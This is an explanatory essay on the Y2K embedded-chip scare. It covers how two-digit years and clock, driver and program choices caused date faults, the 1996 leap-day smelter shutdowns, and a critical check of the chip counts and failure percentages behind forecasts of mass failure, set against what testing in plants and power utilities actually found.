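# The Y2K embedded-chip scare and the estimation of hidden faults

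## How a date gets into an embedded chip and goes wrong

The Y2K embedded-chip scare was a fear in the late 1990s that small computers inside machinery would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. "Y2K", short for "year 2000", was the common name for a weakness in how many computers stored dates. Most of the early discussion concerned office software such as payrolls and bank ledgers, but power stations, hospitals and factories also depended on embedded systems, which are computers built into a machine or device to run it. Governments, analysts and journalists warned that a few per cent of the tens of billions of chips in such equipment would fail at the rollover to 2000. Engineers who tested the equipment found far fewer faults. The gap between the warnings and the test results is of some interest again because manufacturers now put trained AI models into their products, and nobody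 can predict what such a model will do by reading its parameters.

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote a year as two digits, 65 for 1965, because their data was on 80-column punched cards and storage was very expensive. Thomas, who led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, calls this a sensible decision for its time in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He blames programmers who never considered that their work might still be running decades later. Two digits do no harm while every date falls in the same century. But 00 is smaller than 99, so a program that sorts, compares or subtracts years will treat 2000 as earlier than 1999. The problem affected some very old people before 2000. Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1995) describes how Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, received an invitation to kindergarten in 1992, when she was 104, along with other people born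 in '88.

### Chip, device and supervisory system

People who warned about "chips" often meant different kinds of equipment. The chip itself is often a microcontroller, a small single-purpose chip with a fixed program, like the ones in door chimes and washing machines. It sits inside a device such as a smoke detector, a lift controller or a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery in a factory or plant. The supervisory system is the layer above the devices, made up of computers that collect data from the controllers, schedule them and show the data to operators.

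Dates matter more at the higher levels of a control system. In *Occupational Safety and Health Implications of the Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) thought single-chip items such as temperature sensors were unlikely to fail. He thought the same of small assemblies with no timing function, such as valve actuators, unless they worked differently on different days or had a built-in maintenance schedule. He saw the greatest risk in assemblies that keep time and in the computers that run a whole process.

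A worked example in Berger's *A Primer on Embedded Systems* (1998) shows how the levels interact. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, commissioned the primer for its members. In the example, a sensor measures the flow of water in a pipe, which the reader is asked to suppose carries cooling water to a reactor. A small processor turns the measurement into a number from 0 to 255. If the number is 15 or less, the processor sounds an alarm. Otherwise it sends the reading to a central computer, along with the unit's name, the time and a date such as "12,AUG,98". After the rollover, the message would give the year as 00. The alarm would still sound at 15, because that branch of the program does not use the date. Any trouble would start in the central computer, which might file the new readings a hundred years before the old ones.

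### How the clock counts, and how a program reads it

The date in that message came from a real-time clock, a circuit that keeps the date and time while a device is switched off, usually with its own battery. Every microprocessor also has a different kind of "clock", which generates electrical pulses, perhaps 20 million a second, to keep its operations in step, but these pulses carry no date. Berger's list of the minimum parts of an embedded system includes the pulse generator but not the real-time clock.

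Inside a real-time clock, a quartz crystal oscillates at a steady rate and a counter adds up the oscillations. In *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, Kopp (1999) describes a simple design that keeps one running count, which software must convert into a date, and a more elaborate one that carries seconds into minutes and so on up to years. Turley reports in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, a trade article of December 1997, that most clock chips keep the second, minute, hour, day, month and year in one byte each. One byte is enough for everything except the year, which in the common decimal format is stored as two digits and goes from 99 to 00.

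A program seldom reads those bytes directly. A driver, the layer of software next to the hardware, fetches them and passes them to library routines, which pass them to the application, the part of the program that does the device's main job. The century can be lost in the chip or at any one of these steps. Kopp, who had written embedded code himself, lists the ways: a chip designer leaves out the two upper digits to save a little silicon, or wires them permanently to 19; a driver drops them to fit the date into a smaller space; a library routine fills the gap with a constant 19; an application trims them from every record in its log. Berger adds a case in which the hardware is correct. A manufacturer fits a new clock chip with a four-digit year into an old product, but the rest of the software still uses two-digit years, so the new driver reads the full year correctly and then drops the century.

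Desktop computers had their own version of the problem, which mattered to industry because factories widely used rack-mounted PCs as controllers. In the design IBM introduced with its PC AT, the clock chip advanced only a two-digit year, while a separate memory cell held the century, normally 19. After the rollover, many machines therefore started up with a date in 1900. The operating system, DOS, accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099, so it fell back to a default. Thomas gives that default as 1 April 1980, but Neumann lists an old PC that went to 4 January 1980. The April date probably comes from misreading the American form of 4 January, 1-4-1980. Setting the date once by hand fixed many of these machines.

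PLCs were more awkward to deal with. Thomas reports that their built-in software mostly used two-digit years, and that the input and output units attached to them sometimes took the date from their own clocks.

Even so, a wrong year in a clock is a long way from a stopped machine. For the rollover to do harm directly, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The device keeps a date.
2. The date includes the year.
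3. The program uses the year in a decision.
4. The decision affects the machine's work.

Much equipment can be ruled out early as a source of date faults. Turley gives the example of a lift controller, which may run differently at lunchtime, in the evening or at the weekend, but does not usually run differently from one year to the next. Berger's flow sensor keeps a full date, but it can also be ruled out because its alarm depends only on the flow.

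### Three small calculations

A ventilation controller that stores years as two digits might call for service once a year has passed since the last visit. If that visit was in 1999, then in 2000 the program computes 00 − 99 = −99, which is less than 1, so it never calls for service. But if the programmer stored the result in a single byte that cannot hold negative numbers, −99 wraps round to 256 − 99 = 157, and the controller reports that service is 156 years overdue. The same defect therefore gives opposite symptoms, depending on a choice of variable that nobody outside the original design team would know about. A controller that counts running hours since the last service doesn't have this defect because it doesn't use the year.

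A two-digit year can also cause a subtler error, in the weekday. 1 January 2000 was a Saturday. It came 36,524 days after 1 January 1900 (100 years of 365 days, plus 24 leap days from 1904 to 1996), which is 5,217 weeks and 5 days, so 1 January 1900 was a Monday, not a Thursday as Turley mistakenly has it. A lift controller that works out the weekday from the calendar, and takes 00 for 1900, would therefore have run its Monday programme on Saturday 1 January 2000. For two months it would have been two days ahead, running its weekend service on Thursdays and Fridays. From 1 March it would have been only one day ahead, because 1900 had no 29 February. A controller that simply adds one to a weekday counter each midnight doesn't have this fault, because it doesn't use the year.

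The third calculation is whether the year has a 29 February. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, unless it also divides by 100, in which case it must divide by 400 as well, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A programmer who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right, but one who also knew the exception for 100 and not the one for 400 got it wrong. His device would have gone from 28 February straight to 1 March and stayed a day ahead until someone corrected it. Two-digit clock chips generally got the leap year right by luck, because 00 divides by 4, but a program that treated the year as 1900 and applied the full rule would have left out 29 February. Thomas says his teams never found a PC that miscalculated the leap year.

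### The smelter that stopped on day 366

Three years before the rollover, a date fault unrelated to two-digit years stopped production at two aluminium smelters. A smelter makes aluminium by passing a very large current through alumina dissolved in a molten bath, in long rows of cells called potlines. Computers control the alumina feed and the heat balance of the cells. At midnight at the end of December 1996, all of these computers shut down at the Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand, and production stopped in every potline. Two hours later, at midnight in Tasmania, the same thing happened at the Bell Bay smelter. Both plants used a program written by staff at the aluminium company Comalco. Tiwai Point's general manager, David Brewer, said the program did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year. Five cells overheated beyond repair before staff fixed the problem that afternoon, and Brewer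 put the cost of replacing them at more than NZ$1 million. Neumann takes these details from a New Zealand Press Association report of 8 January 1997.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, gave the formula in a 1999 report that Thomas quotes: today equals 366 minus the number of days already counted. In an ordinary year the result runs from 365 on 1 January down to 1 on 31 December. On day 366 it is 0, and the program could handle only positive numbers. The formula does not include the year. The program needed to check whether 1996 had 365 days or 366, and it never did.

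The Center's report is less reliable on geography. It places the plant in Western Australia, but later in the same passage it says the Tasmanian staff heard about "the New Zealand plant shutdown" and prevented their own by manual override. The press report, written about a week after the event, names Tiwai Point and its manager and says both smelters failed. Gifford (2000), in *Y2K monitor has its final fling today*, also says both crashed. So the first plant to fail was in New Zealand, and the Tasmanian staff probably did not prevent a shutdown. Gifford dates the crash to midnight on 30 December, while the press report dates it to midnight on New Year's Eve. Day 366 began at the start of 31 December, which favours Gifford, but the two phrases may well mean the same moment.

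It is harder to say which level failed. The Center calls the controls "PLC-based", but Bearne (2009), in *Current increase, power efficiency improvement and PFC reduction*, mentions no PLCs. He describes Comalco's control system at Bell Bay as having three tiers from 1994: a computer for each cell, a supervisory computer for every 16 cells, and a top-level system with the database and the operators' screens. A fault in the upper tiers would explain a whole plant stopping at once, but the same faulty line of code in every cell's computer would explain it equally well.

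### Date fault, non-compliance, functional failure

The smelters had a date fault, a defect that makes a device compute or store a date wrongly. It led to a functional failure, in which a device stops doing its job or does it wrongly. Most date faults affect only the records. Kopp called these harmless cases "beancounting" failures, because the log shows the wrong year but the machine keeps running. He acknowledged that a logging fault can still cause a functional failure, since in a poorly built system a crash in the logging task can crash other tasks.

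Leap day in 2000 produced some clear examples. In Japan, seismographs at more than 20 sites recorded 29 February as 1 March, the *Deseret News* reported in *Leap day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide*. At a dam in Iwate prefecture, a screen that displayed data on water leakage stopped working, but the dam operated normally. Whether this was a functional failure depends on whether the word applies to the disabled display or only to the operation of the dam.

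Non-compliance is the widest of the terms. It covers any departure from the agreed rules for handling dates, including a wrong date on a printout. According to Anderson's summary, the standard from the IEEE, the American engineers' institute, defined equipment as compliant if it could process date-dependent data within and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. A data logger that printed the year 2000 as 1900 was therefore non-compliant even if it kept logging correctly. A survey of non-compliance will normally find more cases than a survey of functional failures in the same equipment, and anyone who treats the first count as the second will expect too many machines to stop.

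### Why inspectors could not simply look

An engineer checking a device for the four conditions had to find out what its program did, but the program was usually inaccessible. Manufacturers burned it into read-only memory, which keeps its contents without power and can't be altered by the processor. In cheap microcontrollers, that memory is part of the chip, which is often soldered to the board, so Turley expected that some owners would have to replace whole circuit boards. Some newer devices used flash memory, which can be reprogrammed without removing the chip.

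Watching the program run was no easier. Berger explains that when the processor, memory and clock are separate chips, an engineer can watch data pass between them along copper tracks. A microcontroller has all of these on one piece of silicon, which makes this difficult or impossible. Inspectors could not rely on part numbers either. A custom-made chip may contain a real-time clock that no catalogue lists, so a device with a clock looks like one without. A clock chip that stores a four-digit year can also mislead an inspector, because the device may still fail if its driver discards the century.

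Documentation was often missing as well. Equipment makers commonly bought their electronics from specialist firms, so the plant that needed information about a chip was two companies removed from the people who had it. Anderson found that few organisations had an inventory of their program source code, or even of the components inside their process-control systems. Some manufacturers had merged or closed. Others kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, or did not have the information themselves. Much of the ladder logic, the language engineers use to program PLCs, was undocumented. Anderson cites one small part of the US Defense Department's inventory, in which about half of the 3,962 systems with embedded chips still needed investigation.

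Engineers therefore had to test devices from the outside. In a roll-forward test, an engineer sets a device's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watches what it does. Kopp advised doing this on an offline copy of the system. This was straightforward for firms that had built their own systems, but firms that had bought a finished system had to pay whatever the supplier asked. Neumann noted in 1998 that some systems crossed into 2000 without trouble but collapsed when their owners set the clock back to the correct date.

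## The argument that billions of chips would fail

An engineer could check the four conditions on one device at a time, but nobody could check them on every device in the world. The people who expected mass failure got round this by multiplying. They took a count of all the chips in use and a percentage that they believed to be faulty, and the product was so large that even a small part of it looked dangerous. No one author set out the whole argument, but its pieces fit together as five premises:

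1. Tens of billions of chips are in use.
2. A few per cent of them have date faults.
3. A faulty chip stops the machine it sits in.
4. The machines stop together, backups included.
5. Nobody can find and replace the faulty chips in time.

The conclusion that machinery would stop on a large scale at the rollover needs all five, but the multiplication makes the argument hard to refute. Suppose a billion chips are faulty, and a sceptic shows that only one in a thousand of them stops a machine. That still leaves a million stopped machines. With 400,000 faulty chips, the same rate leaves 400. The result therefore depends heavily on the count and the percentage, and on whether they describe the same chips.

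### Who argued it and who doubted it

In October 1998, the US House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight (1998) wrote in *The Year 2000 Problem* that as many as 25 billion microchips might be in use, and that between 2 and 5% had the date problem, "a tiny fraction of a huge number". Two months earlier, the OECD (1998), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had made the same argument in *The Year 2000*, a draft for a ministerial conference. It called the failure rate of embedded systems very low, but considered the number of hidden devices a significant challenge.

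Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, put the chance of a severe global recession at 60% in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), and wrote that millions, perhaps billions, of embedded chips could crash. He said that there was nothing scientific about the 60%, that it rested mostly on the slow progress of the US government's own computer repairs, and that most embedded chips were probably not sensitive to dates. The article *Year 2000: Worse than it Seems* described hidden computer systems as the source of the greatest problems in most organisations.

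Lifts were the favourite example of a machine that a faulty chip could stop. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) told computer staff that a lift can stop altogether if it misses a scheduled service, so a date that fell back to 1900 would upset the schedule and probably stop the lift. But as with the ventilation controller described earlier, the service would look overdue only if the program lost the minus sign. Turley doubted that a lift, a traffic-light controller or a car engine would stop, because their designers take care to prevent it. He expected a long and dull round of maintenance instead, with some problems still unidentified well into the next decade. Even so, managers at Heathrow told Thomas that they would have to close the airport if its lifts failed.

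The fear that machines would stop together came from engineers, and it was the best-founded part of the argument. Plants protect themselves against breakdown with duplicate or triplicate controllers. If three controllers fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given night, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if all three run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that it has a date fault, the chance of losing all three is 1%, ten thousand times higher. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail together because they share a defect or a trigger. A backup of the same design gives no protection against such a failure.

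Jim Henderson, technical director of the Glasgow firm Real Time Engineering, made this point in Process Engineering's *TIME for a change?* (2000). (The article must date from 1997, not 2000, because Henderson's study for the British safety regulator was still to appear that December and would leave 24 months for action.) The International Y2K Cooperation Center repeated the warning for PLCs in 1999, in the report that Thomas quotes. It expected the rollover to leave many PLCs unaffected, but thought the rest would tend to fail catastrophically because their programs depended on the date and had little memory to spare for handling errors. Michehl Gent, president of the North American Electric Reliability Council, described the same mechanism on a larger scale when he warned in June 1998 that the coincident loss of several facilities could stress the electric system until an outage spread over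 a large area.

A writer in Machine Design disputed the whole statistical case. He argued that electric companies already cope with control processors that overheat, and that for a large number of processors to fail at the same moment is "a statistical impossibility". That is right about overheating, because processors overheat independently of one another, but not about a date fault, which every affected clock in a time zone would reach in the same second. His better objection was that relatively few systems have critical functions that depend on the right date. If so, a date fault would disrupt few critical functions even if it struck every affected clock at once.

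The most quoted remark about finding the chips in time came from Andy Grove, the head of the chip maker Intel. Senator Robert Bennett retold it in a speech of May 1998, which FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* reprints. Grove said the problem was very serious because "you don't know where the embedded chips are embedded." In his example, a home thermostat might fail on New Year's Day, and its manufacturer could not say whether it would because it had bought the chips without caring whether they had a date function. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the thermostat would fail this way only if its program acted on a date that the manufacturer did not know was there.

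Faulty chips were still hard to find and fix. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999), which Bennett chaired, wrote in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that the faulty share was relatively small, but that owners might have to replace millions of chips, most of them hard to reach or modify. The consultant Peter de Jager told Dataquest, for *Embedded '00's*, that the nearest thing to a method was to list all electronically controlled equipment, ask whether anyone would care if each item failed, and work out how best to restore it. He thought this was pure logic and hardly a methodology. Suppliers were not always willing to help. Control Design's *How much will Y2K cost you?* describes one whose lawyers advised against certifying its products because customers could program a date fault into them.

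De Jager's rough method contains a reply to the fifth premise, though. If a plant's managers know which machines it can't do without, they don't need to find every faulty chip. They have to check those machines and arrange a way to manage without the others. Andy Kyte, a research director at the consultancy Gartner Group, gave much the same advice. According to Tech Monitor, he told companies to start risk assessments at once, to put engineers, not the IT department, in charge of them, and to avoid getting stuck compiling inventories. He said the best precaution for 95% of embedded systems was to switch the machine off over midnight.

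### How many chips there were

The smallest of the worldwide counts, 7 billion, is one year's output. Citing a British government report, Thomas writes that around 7 billion embedded systems were "distributed worldwide" in 1996, which a reader could easily take for the number in place. The report was a February 1998 campaign brochure from Action 2000, the agency the government had set up to raise awareness of the problem. Mick Parker, who managed Y2K work at the electronics distributor RS Components, used the same figure in a seminar talk that *The millennium bug* (1999) covered in the journal *Facilities*. He compared it with the 200 million personal computers sold in 1995, so he plainly meant sales. Action 2000 also supplied a speaker for the seminar, so the two statements probably come from the same source.

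Two other sources confirm that 7 billion was the number of chips shipped in a year. McCormick wrote in *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* that manufacturers shipped over 7 billion microprocessors and microcontrollers in 1996, and tens of billions including earlier years. The House committee put 1997 shipments at 7 billion microchips.

The larger figures are estimates of the stock, meaning everything in use at one time. The OECD wrote that the number of installed chips was "as high as 25 billion" and gave no source. The House committee's "as many as 25 billion" may come from Ann Coffou of Giga Group, another firm of analysts, who testified to Congress in March 1997. But the committee's footnote to her testimony stands after the percentage of faulty chips and may cover only that. Both bodies were giving a ceiling, which tends to get lost when somebody multiplies it. Gartner's estimate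 was twice as large. Shortly before the rollover the NZ Herald reported it as 50 billion embedded devices in daily use, in anything from toasters to nuclear reactors, or about ten for every person on the planet. (With six billion people it is nearer eight.)

At 7 billion a year, 25 billion chips are about three and a half years' production and 50 billion are about seven. Either total could be right, depending on how long chips stay in use. That has to be guessed, because manufacturers know how many chips they ship but nobody records how many are scrapped.

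The estimates also covered different things. The House committee counted microchips, which include memory chips that run no program. Gartner counted devices, and one device may contain several processors. Parker's list of embedded systems ranged from pre-programmed chips to PLCs to linked PC systems, although a PLC itself contains many chips. The loosest figure is in the FindLaw article, which gave a total of 35 billion embedded chips for the United States alone and, a few paragraphs later, quoted the House committee's figure of 25 billion for the entire world.

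None of this refutes the first premise, since a few years' output at 7 billion a year adds up to tens of billions. But most of those chips are the cheapest and simplest kinds, because those are what manufacturers sell by the billion. A failure percentage multiplied by the total therefore has to describe those chips too.

### Where the percentages came from

Most of the percentages are less well sourced than the counts. The OECD attributed its 1 to 3% to "experts" and named none. It had compiled its chapter on economic effects mainly from existing studies and press reports. The House committee took its 2 to 5% from Coffou's testimony, which was nineteen months old by then. The two ranges overlap but refer to different quantities. The OECD called its figure a failure rate, while the House committee was describing chips that "have the date problem", which may never cause a failure.

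Official reports also borrowed claims from people who were warning about Y2K. In February 1999 the Senate committee wrote that testers had already detected problems in medical treatment devices, water and electricity control systems, runway lighting and building security, citing a later edition of Yardeni's recession book. A reader who saw the claim in both places could have counted one piece of evidence as two.

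The British figures, at least, were based on tests. According to Thomas, Action 2000 reported that around 5% of embedded systems failed millennium compliance tests in 1997 research. A failure rate of 15% was typical in manufacturing, and the rate for more sophisticated systems was between 50 and 80%.

However, equipment could fail a compliance test and still work. Britain's standards body, BSI, had published four rules for compliance in January 1997. The first required that no value for the current date interrupt operation. The others required that date functions behave consistently before, during and after 2000, that every interface and data store specify the century, either explicitly or by an unambiguous rule, and that software treat 2000 as a leap year. Only the first rule was about whether a machine kept running. Thomas doesn't say which tests the 1997 researchers used, but any test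 based on similar rules would have failed a good deal of equipment that would have kept running.

The three British percentages can also be used to estimate how much of the equipment was sophisticated. If only sophisticated systems failed, at a rate of 50 to 80%, then an overall failure rate of 5% means that they made up between 6 and 10% of the sample (5 ÷ 80 and 5 ÷ 50). For the manufacturing rate of 15%, the share is between 19 and 30%. If some simple systems failed as well, the shares were smaller. A factory could therefore have three times the general failure rate because more of its equipment was sophisticated, even if its equipment of each kind was no worse than elsewhere.

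For the same reason, the 5% applies only to a population with the same mixture as the sample, not to all the world's chips. The researchers' sample presumably consisted of equipment that businesses had reason to test. Few businesses would have tested a door chime, but a worldwide count includes every one. Multiplying 5% by 7 billion gives 350 million faulty systems from the production of 1996 alone, but this calculation applies the sample's rate to a different population.

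### Andy Kyte's classes

Kyte avoided this mistake by giving each kind of system its own rate. Tech Monitor reported these rates from a Gartner symposium where he rejected the press's "Armageddon" view of embedded systems.

| Class | Kyte's forecast | What he expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers, as in washing machines and door chimes | 1 in 100,000 | Failure of the system containing one |
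| Microprocessors mounted on the same board as a real-time clock | 7% | Transient date anomalies |
| The same microprocessors | 2% | Persistent problems |
| Microprocessors that reach a clock only indirectly, over a network | Under 0.25% | Failure |
| Large embedded systems, as in factories, telephone networks and petrochemical plants | At least 35% | Anomalous data processing at some time through 2001 |

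The rates differ because the kinds of system differ in their access to the date. Microcontrollers seldom have a real-time clock. Kyte said they "don't even know what planet they're on" and offered to eat any fax machine that failed as midnight passed. A microprocessor runs more complex programs, but it has no date by itself either. The risk arises when a program is combined with a clock, and it is greatest in large systems, which contain many of both and do most of the recording and scheduling.

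These were forecasts, and Tech Monitor does not report what data Kyte had for them. The NZ Herald also worded them differently. Tech Monitor reports that "just 7%" of clock-mounted microprocessors would show transient anomalies, while the Herald reports "at least 7 per cent", which turns a reassurance into a minimum. The Herald also places the problems at the rollover itself, while Tech Monitor describes anomalous data processing through 2001. The Herald may have used a different Gartner document, but it gave readers a slightly more alarming forecast with the same numbers.

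Kyte was trying to calm people down and Action 2000 was trying to get them to act, but both gave very high fault rates for the most complex systems and low rates for embedded systems in general. Neither located the danger in the billions of small chips. Kyte's 35% and Action 2000's 50 to 80% can't be compared directly, because Kyte was forecasting odd behaviour over several years and Action 2000 was reporting failed tests.

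### The sums

Multiplying Gartner's 50 billion devices by its 2% rate for persistent problems gives 1 billion lasting failures, but the two figures cover different sets of devices. Kyte gave the 2% rate for microprocessors mounted with a clock, while the 50 billion includes devices of every kind. The rate itself looks unremarkable because it is in the middle of the OECD's range and at the bottom of the House committee's.

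He also said that more than 80% of all silicon devices contained microcontrollers, which is at least 40 billion of the 50 billion. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would give 400,000 failures among those 40 billion, while the wrong rate of 2% would give 800 million, or 2,000 times as many.

Tech Monitor gives no breakdown of the other 10 billion, but the number of failures can still be bounded. If all 10 billion were microprocessors mounted with a clock, which is certainly far too many, they would produce 200 million persistent problems and 700 million transient ones. If all of them reached a clock only indirectly, they would produce fewer than 25 million failures. Even under the first assumption, the persistent and transient cases total about 900 million with the microcontrollers included, which is less than the billion from the careless sum. The persistent cases alone are 0.4% of the 50 billion.

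The 35% rate for large embedded systems can't be added to the other rates in this calculation, because it is a share of systems and the others are shares of chips or small devices. A petrochemical plant's control system, for example, counts as one system but contains many microcontrollers and microprocessors.

The following table gives the result of the multiplication for each of the main published figures. None of the results is a sound forecast, but they show the range that anyone could have calculated in 1998 and 1999.

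| Source of the rate | Count | Rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 25 billion installed chips | 1–3% | 250–750 million |
| House committee | 25 billion microchips in use | 2–5% | 500 million–1.25 billion |
| FindLaw | 35 billion chips in the US | 1–5% | 350 million–1.75 billion |
| Kyte's rate for clock-mounted microprocessors, misapplied to all devices | 50 billion devices | 2% | 1 billion |
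| Kyte's rate for microcontrollers | 40 billion microcontrollers | 0.001% | 400,000 |

A smaller total does not necessarily mean less harm. If 400,000 microcontrollers fail and nearly all of them are in kitchens, the result is a nuisance, but a few hundred faults in refinery control systems could be much worse. Kyte's classes allow for this difference, while a single worldwide percentage gives a refrigerator the same weight as a refinery.

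### The Senate committee's 0.001 per cent

In its last report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee wrote that analysis of testing in the last quarter of 1999 had predicted a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, down from the 2 to 3% projected in late 1998 and early 1999. For 25 billion chips, the new rate gives 250,000 failures instead of 500 to 750 million.

This may be a measurement replacing a guess, but the committee does not say who did the analysis, how many chips they tested, which industries the chips came from or what counted as a failure, and it gives no reference for the analysis. It also writes that the analysis "predicted" the rate, so someone extrapolated from the tests to a wider population, which the committee does not describe. The older figure is not much better documented. When the committee introduced the problem of embedded processors in February 1999,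 it called the faulty share relatively small and gave no percentage.

The new rate of 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, exactly the rate that Kyte had given for microcontrollers alone. This may be a coincidence, since two analysts could easily arrive at such a round number separately. Or the old and new figures may describe different populations, with 2 to 3% referring to equipment that has a clock and 0.001% to chips in general, most of which have none. In that case, we can learn little from the drop about how faulty any particular kind of device turned out to be.

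Kyte's classes give a way to test whether 0.001% could be the failure rate for all chips. If microcontrollers are 80% of the total and fail at 0.001%, they contribute 0.0008 percentage points to the overall rate, which leaves 0.0002 points for everything else. At a persistent rate of 2%, clock-mounted microprocessors would account for all of that remainder if they made up just one chip in 10,000, or 5 million of the world's 50 billion. That seems very few for all the factories, hospitals and telephone exchanges on the planet. So either 0.001% is a rate for the simple chips only, or Kyte's 2% was probably much too high.

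The definition of failure may also have changed. The House committee's 2 to 5% covered any chip with the date problem, and a tester in late 1999 who counted only devices that stopped working would have reported far fewer, even from the same equipment. By then many owners had repaired or replaced their worst devices, so tests on the rest would have found fewer faults than tests two years earlier. The Senate committee doesn't address either possibility. Its figure is good evidence that people close to the testing had stopped believing in 2 to 3% by the end of 1999, but it is poor evidence for any particular rate.

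The choice of rate made a large difference to planning. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Its engineers should have expected 800 to 1,200 faulty ones at a rate of 2 to 3%, but only 0.4, or probably none, at 0.001%. Neither rate came from a population that resembled an oil platform, so the engineers could choose between them only by testing the equipment.

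## What tests found in power stations, factories and buildings

Nobody tested every chip. The owner of 40,000 microprocessors on oil platforms had to choose which devices to test, and most of the results published before 2000 depend on similar choices. Engineers generally listed the equipment, crossed off whatever did not use the date, asked the suppliers about the rest, and tested what was still in doubt. They could miss a faulty device at any of these stages.

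### How plants chose and tested equipment

An inventory normally recorded the manufacturer, name, model and serial number of each device. Redmond Channel Partner warned that one embedded system can contain others, so a list of every device in a plant could still miss some of the computers inside them. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, a single circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from various makers.

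Engineers had good reason to rule out many programmable logic controllers (PLCs). In *Year 2000: No Surprises*, a February 1998 article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, the consultant Bob Brown said most PLCs work with elapsed time, not dates. Dan Miklovic of Gartner added that until recently most had no real-time clock. He expected more trouble from "smart" instruments that calculate when they next need recalibrating, and from the PCs that supervised the controllers. But Ken Owen, of the engineering firm Fluor Daniel, thought any assumption was dangerous until someone had asked how the plant used its controllers.

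A case in Berger's primer supports Owen. A remote terminal unit, which gathers readings at a site such as a substation and sends them to a control centre, was known to handle dates, but engineers could not identify a clock chip on its circuit board. They replaced its microprocessor with an in-circuit emulator, which behaves like the processor and records what it does, and saw the program using dates. Anyone who sorted devices by looking for clock chips would have missed this one.

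Some firms instead ranked systems by what would happen if they failed. Azamul Kahrim, Y2K project manager at the Canadian oil producer Syncrude, told IndustryWeek (*Far from the madding code*) that it was impossible to know everything about every embedded system. Like de Jager, his team started from the consequences of failure and dealt with the worst cases first. If they could not test a system, they would repair, replace or retire it.

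Suppliers' statements were the cheapest evidence, where suppliers would give them, but they covered only what the supplier had sold. Mitsubishi Electric told its PLC customers that the problem affected only processors with a clock function, and listed the models. For its own tests, it selected the 15 items relating to PLCs from a 31-item standard by SEMATECH, an American chip-industry research body. Rockwell Automation found most of its PLCs free of problems, but warned that customers' programmers might have masked out two digits of the year to save memory. Schneider Automation told owners of its two-digit controllers to make sure their own programs did not subtract or divide, presumably meaning with the year. A plant could therefore have an accurate supplier's statement about a controller and still have a date fault in the program its own staff had written.

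A roll-forward test came closest to the actual event, but it was risky. The Redmond Channel Partner guide describes how its writer once declined to reset the date on the boiler controls of a large care facility, because he might have disabled the boiler permanently. A device could also pass at midnight and go wrong later. The ventilation controller that never calls for service after 1999 would pass, because it does nothing visible at the rollover, and finding a leap-year fault takes a separate test at the end of February. Testing devices one at a time also misses their effects on one another. ABB, which supplied equipment to power companies, pointed out that a utility could know the weaknesses of its critical components and still not know how the whole system would behave.

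Berger describes a way to examine a device without touching its clock. An engineer connects a logic analyser, which records the signals on the circuit's copper tracks, and sets it to trigger when the program reads the year from the clock chip. If the program does not read the century at about the same time, Berger considers this reasonably conclusive evidence of a Y2K problem. The evidence is weaker than that, because a program repaired by windowing gets the date right without reading the century. Thomas describes this common repair, in which a program keeps its two-digit years but treats 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019. The test can also miss a fault, because a program can read the century and then discard it.

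This kind of examination was expensive, so it made sense mainly when an owner had many identical devices. The utility with the remote terminal units had many of the same kind, so one analysis covered them all. But the Senate committee warned that a manufacturer might use different chips in devices with the same name, model number and year. John Gunn, who checked the waste-water plant at North Shore City in New Zealand, told the NZ Herald that his suspect chips came from a variety of manufacturers, so finding one did not help him identify the others.

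Survey results were also uncertain because people did not always mean the same thing by testing. In a Packaging World survey of the packaging industry, 75% of respondents said their companies had tested all appropriate equipment, but a significant number of them had replaced the word "tested" with "evaluated", which may have meant only reading the supplier's letter.

Most of these weaknesses would lead engineers to miss faults, so the counts that follow are probably somewhat low. But some owners replaced devices on suspicion, which would have raised the counts if anyone recorded the replacements as faults.

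### Electric power

The electricity industry produced the broadest results. In spring 1998 the US Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which sets operating standards for the continent's grids, to assess whether utilities would be ready. NERC collected reports from the utilities rather than relying on a sample. In August 1998, 144 of the roughly 200 organisations that run the bulk supply took part. By NERC's January 1999 report, about 98% of all supply and delivery organisations were participating.

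Most of the published percentages measured how much work the utilities had finished. Utilities reported completing 44% of their repairs and tests by November 1998 and, according to IndustryWeek's *Electric Utility Industry Ready For 2000, Says Y2K Report*, more than 75% by the end of March 1999. Readers could easily mistake these figures for fault rates. ESJ's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999) described more than half of critical power systems as "free of possible Y2K problems", which suggests that nearly half had problems. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1999) instead gives a little over half as the share of critical components that utilities had tested by the end of December.

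NERC reported in an August 1999 press release, *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready*, that fewer than 3% of mission-critical components had any Y2K-related problem. This figure measures non-compliance, and most of the errors were nuisances such as wrong dates on displays. It is close to the 1 to 3% that the OECD had called a failure rate. The forecasters may therefore have had roughly the right percentage for equipment of this kind but mistaken a rate of non-compliance for a rate of failure.

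NERC wrote that "in most cases" Y2K did not affect the functions that keep generators running and electricity flowing, which implies that in some cases it did. The press release gives neither the number of these cases nor the number of components the utilities had tested, so we cannot calculate a rate of functional failure from it.

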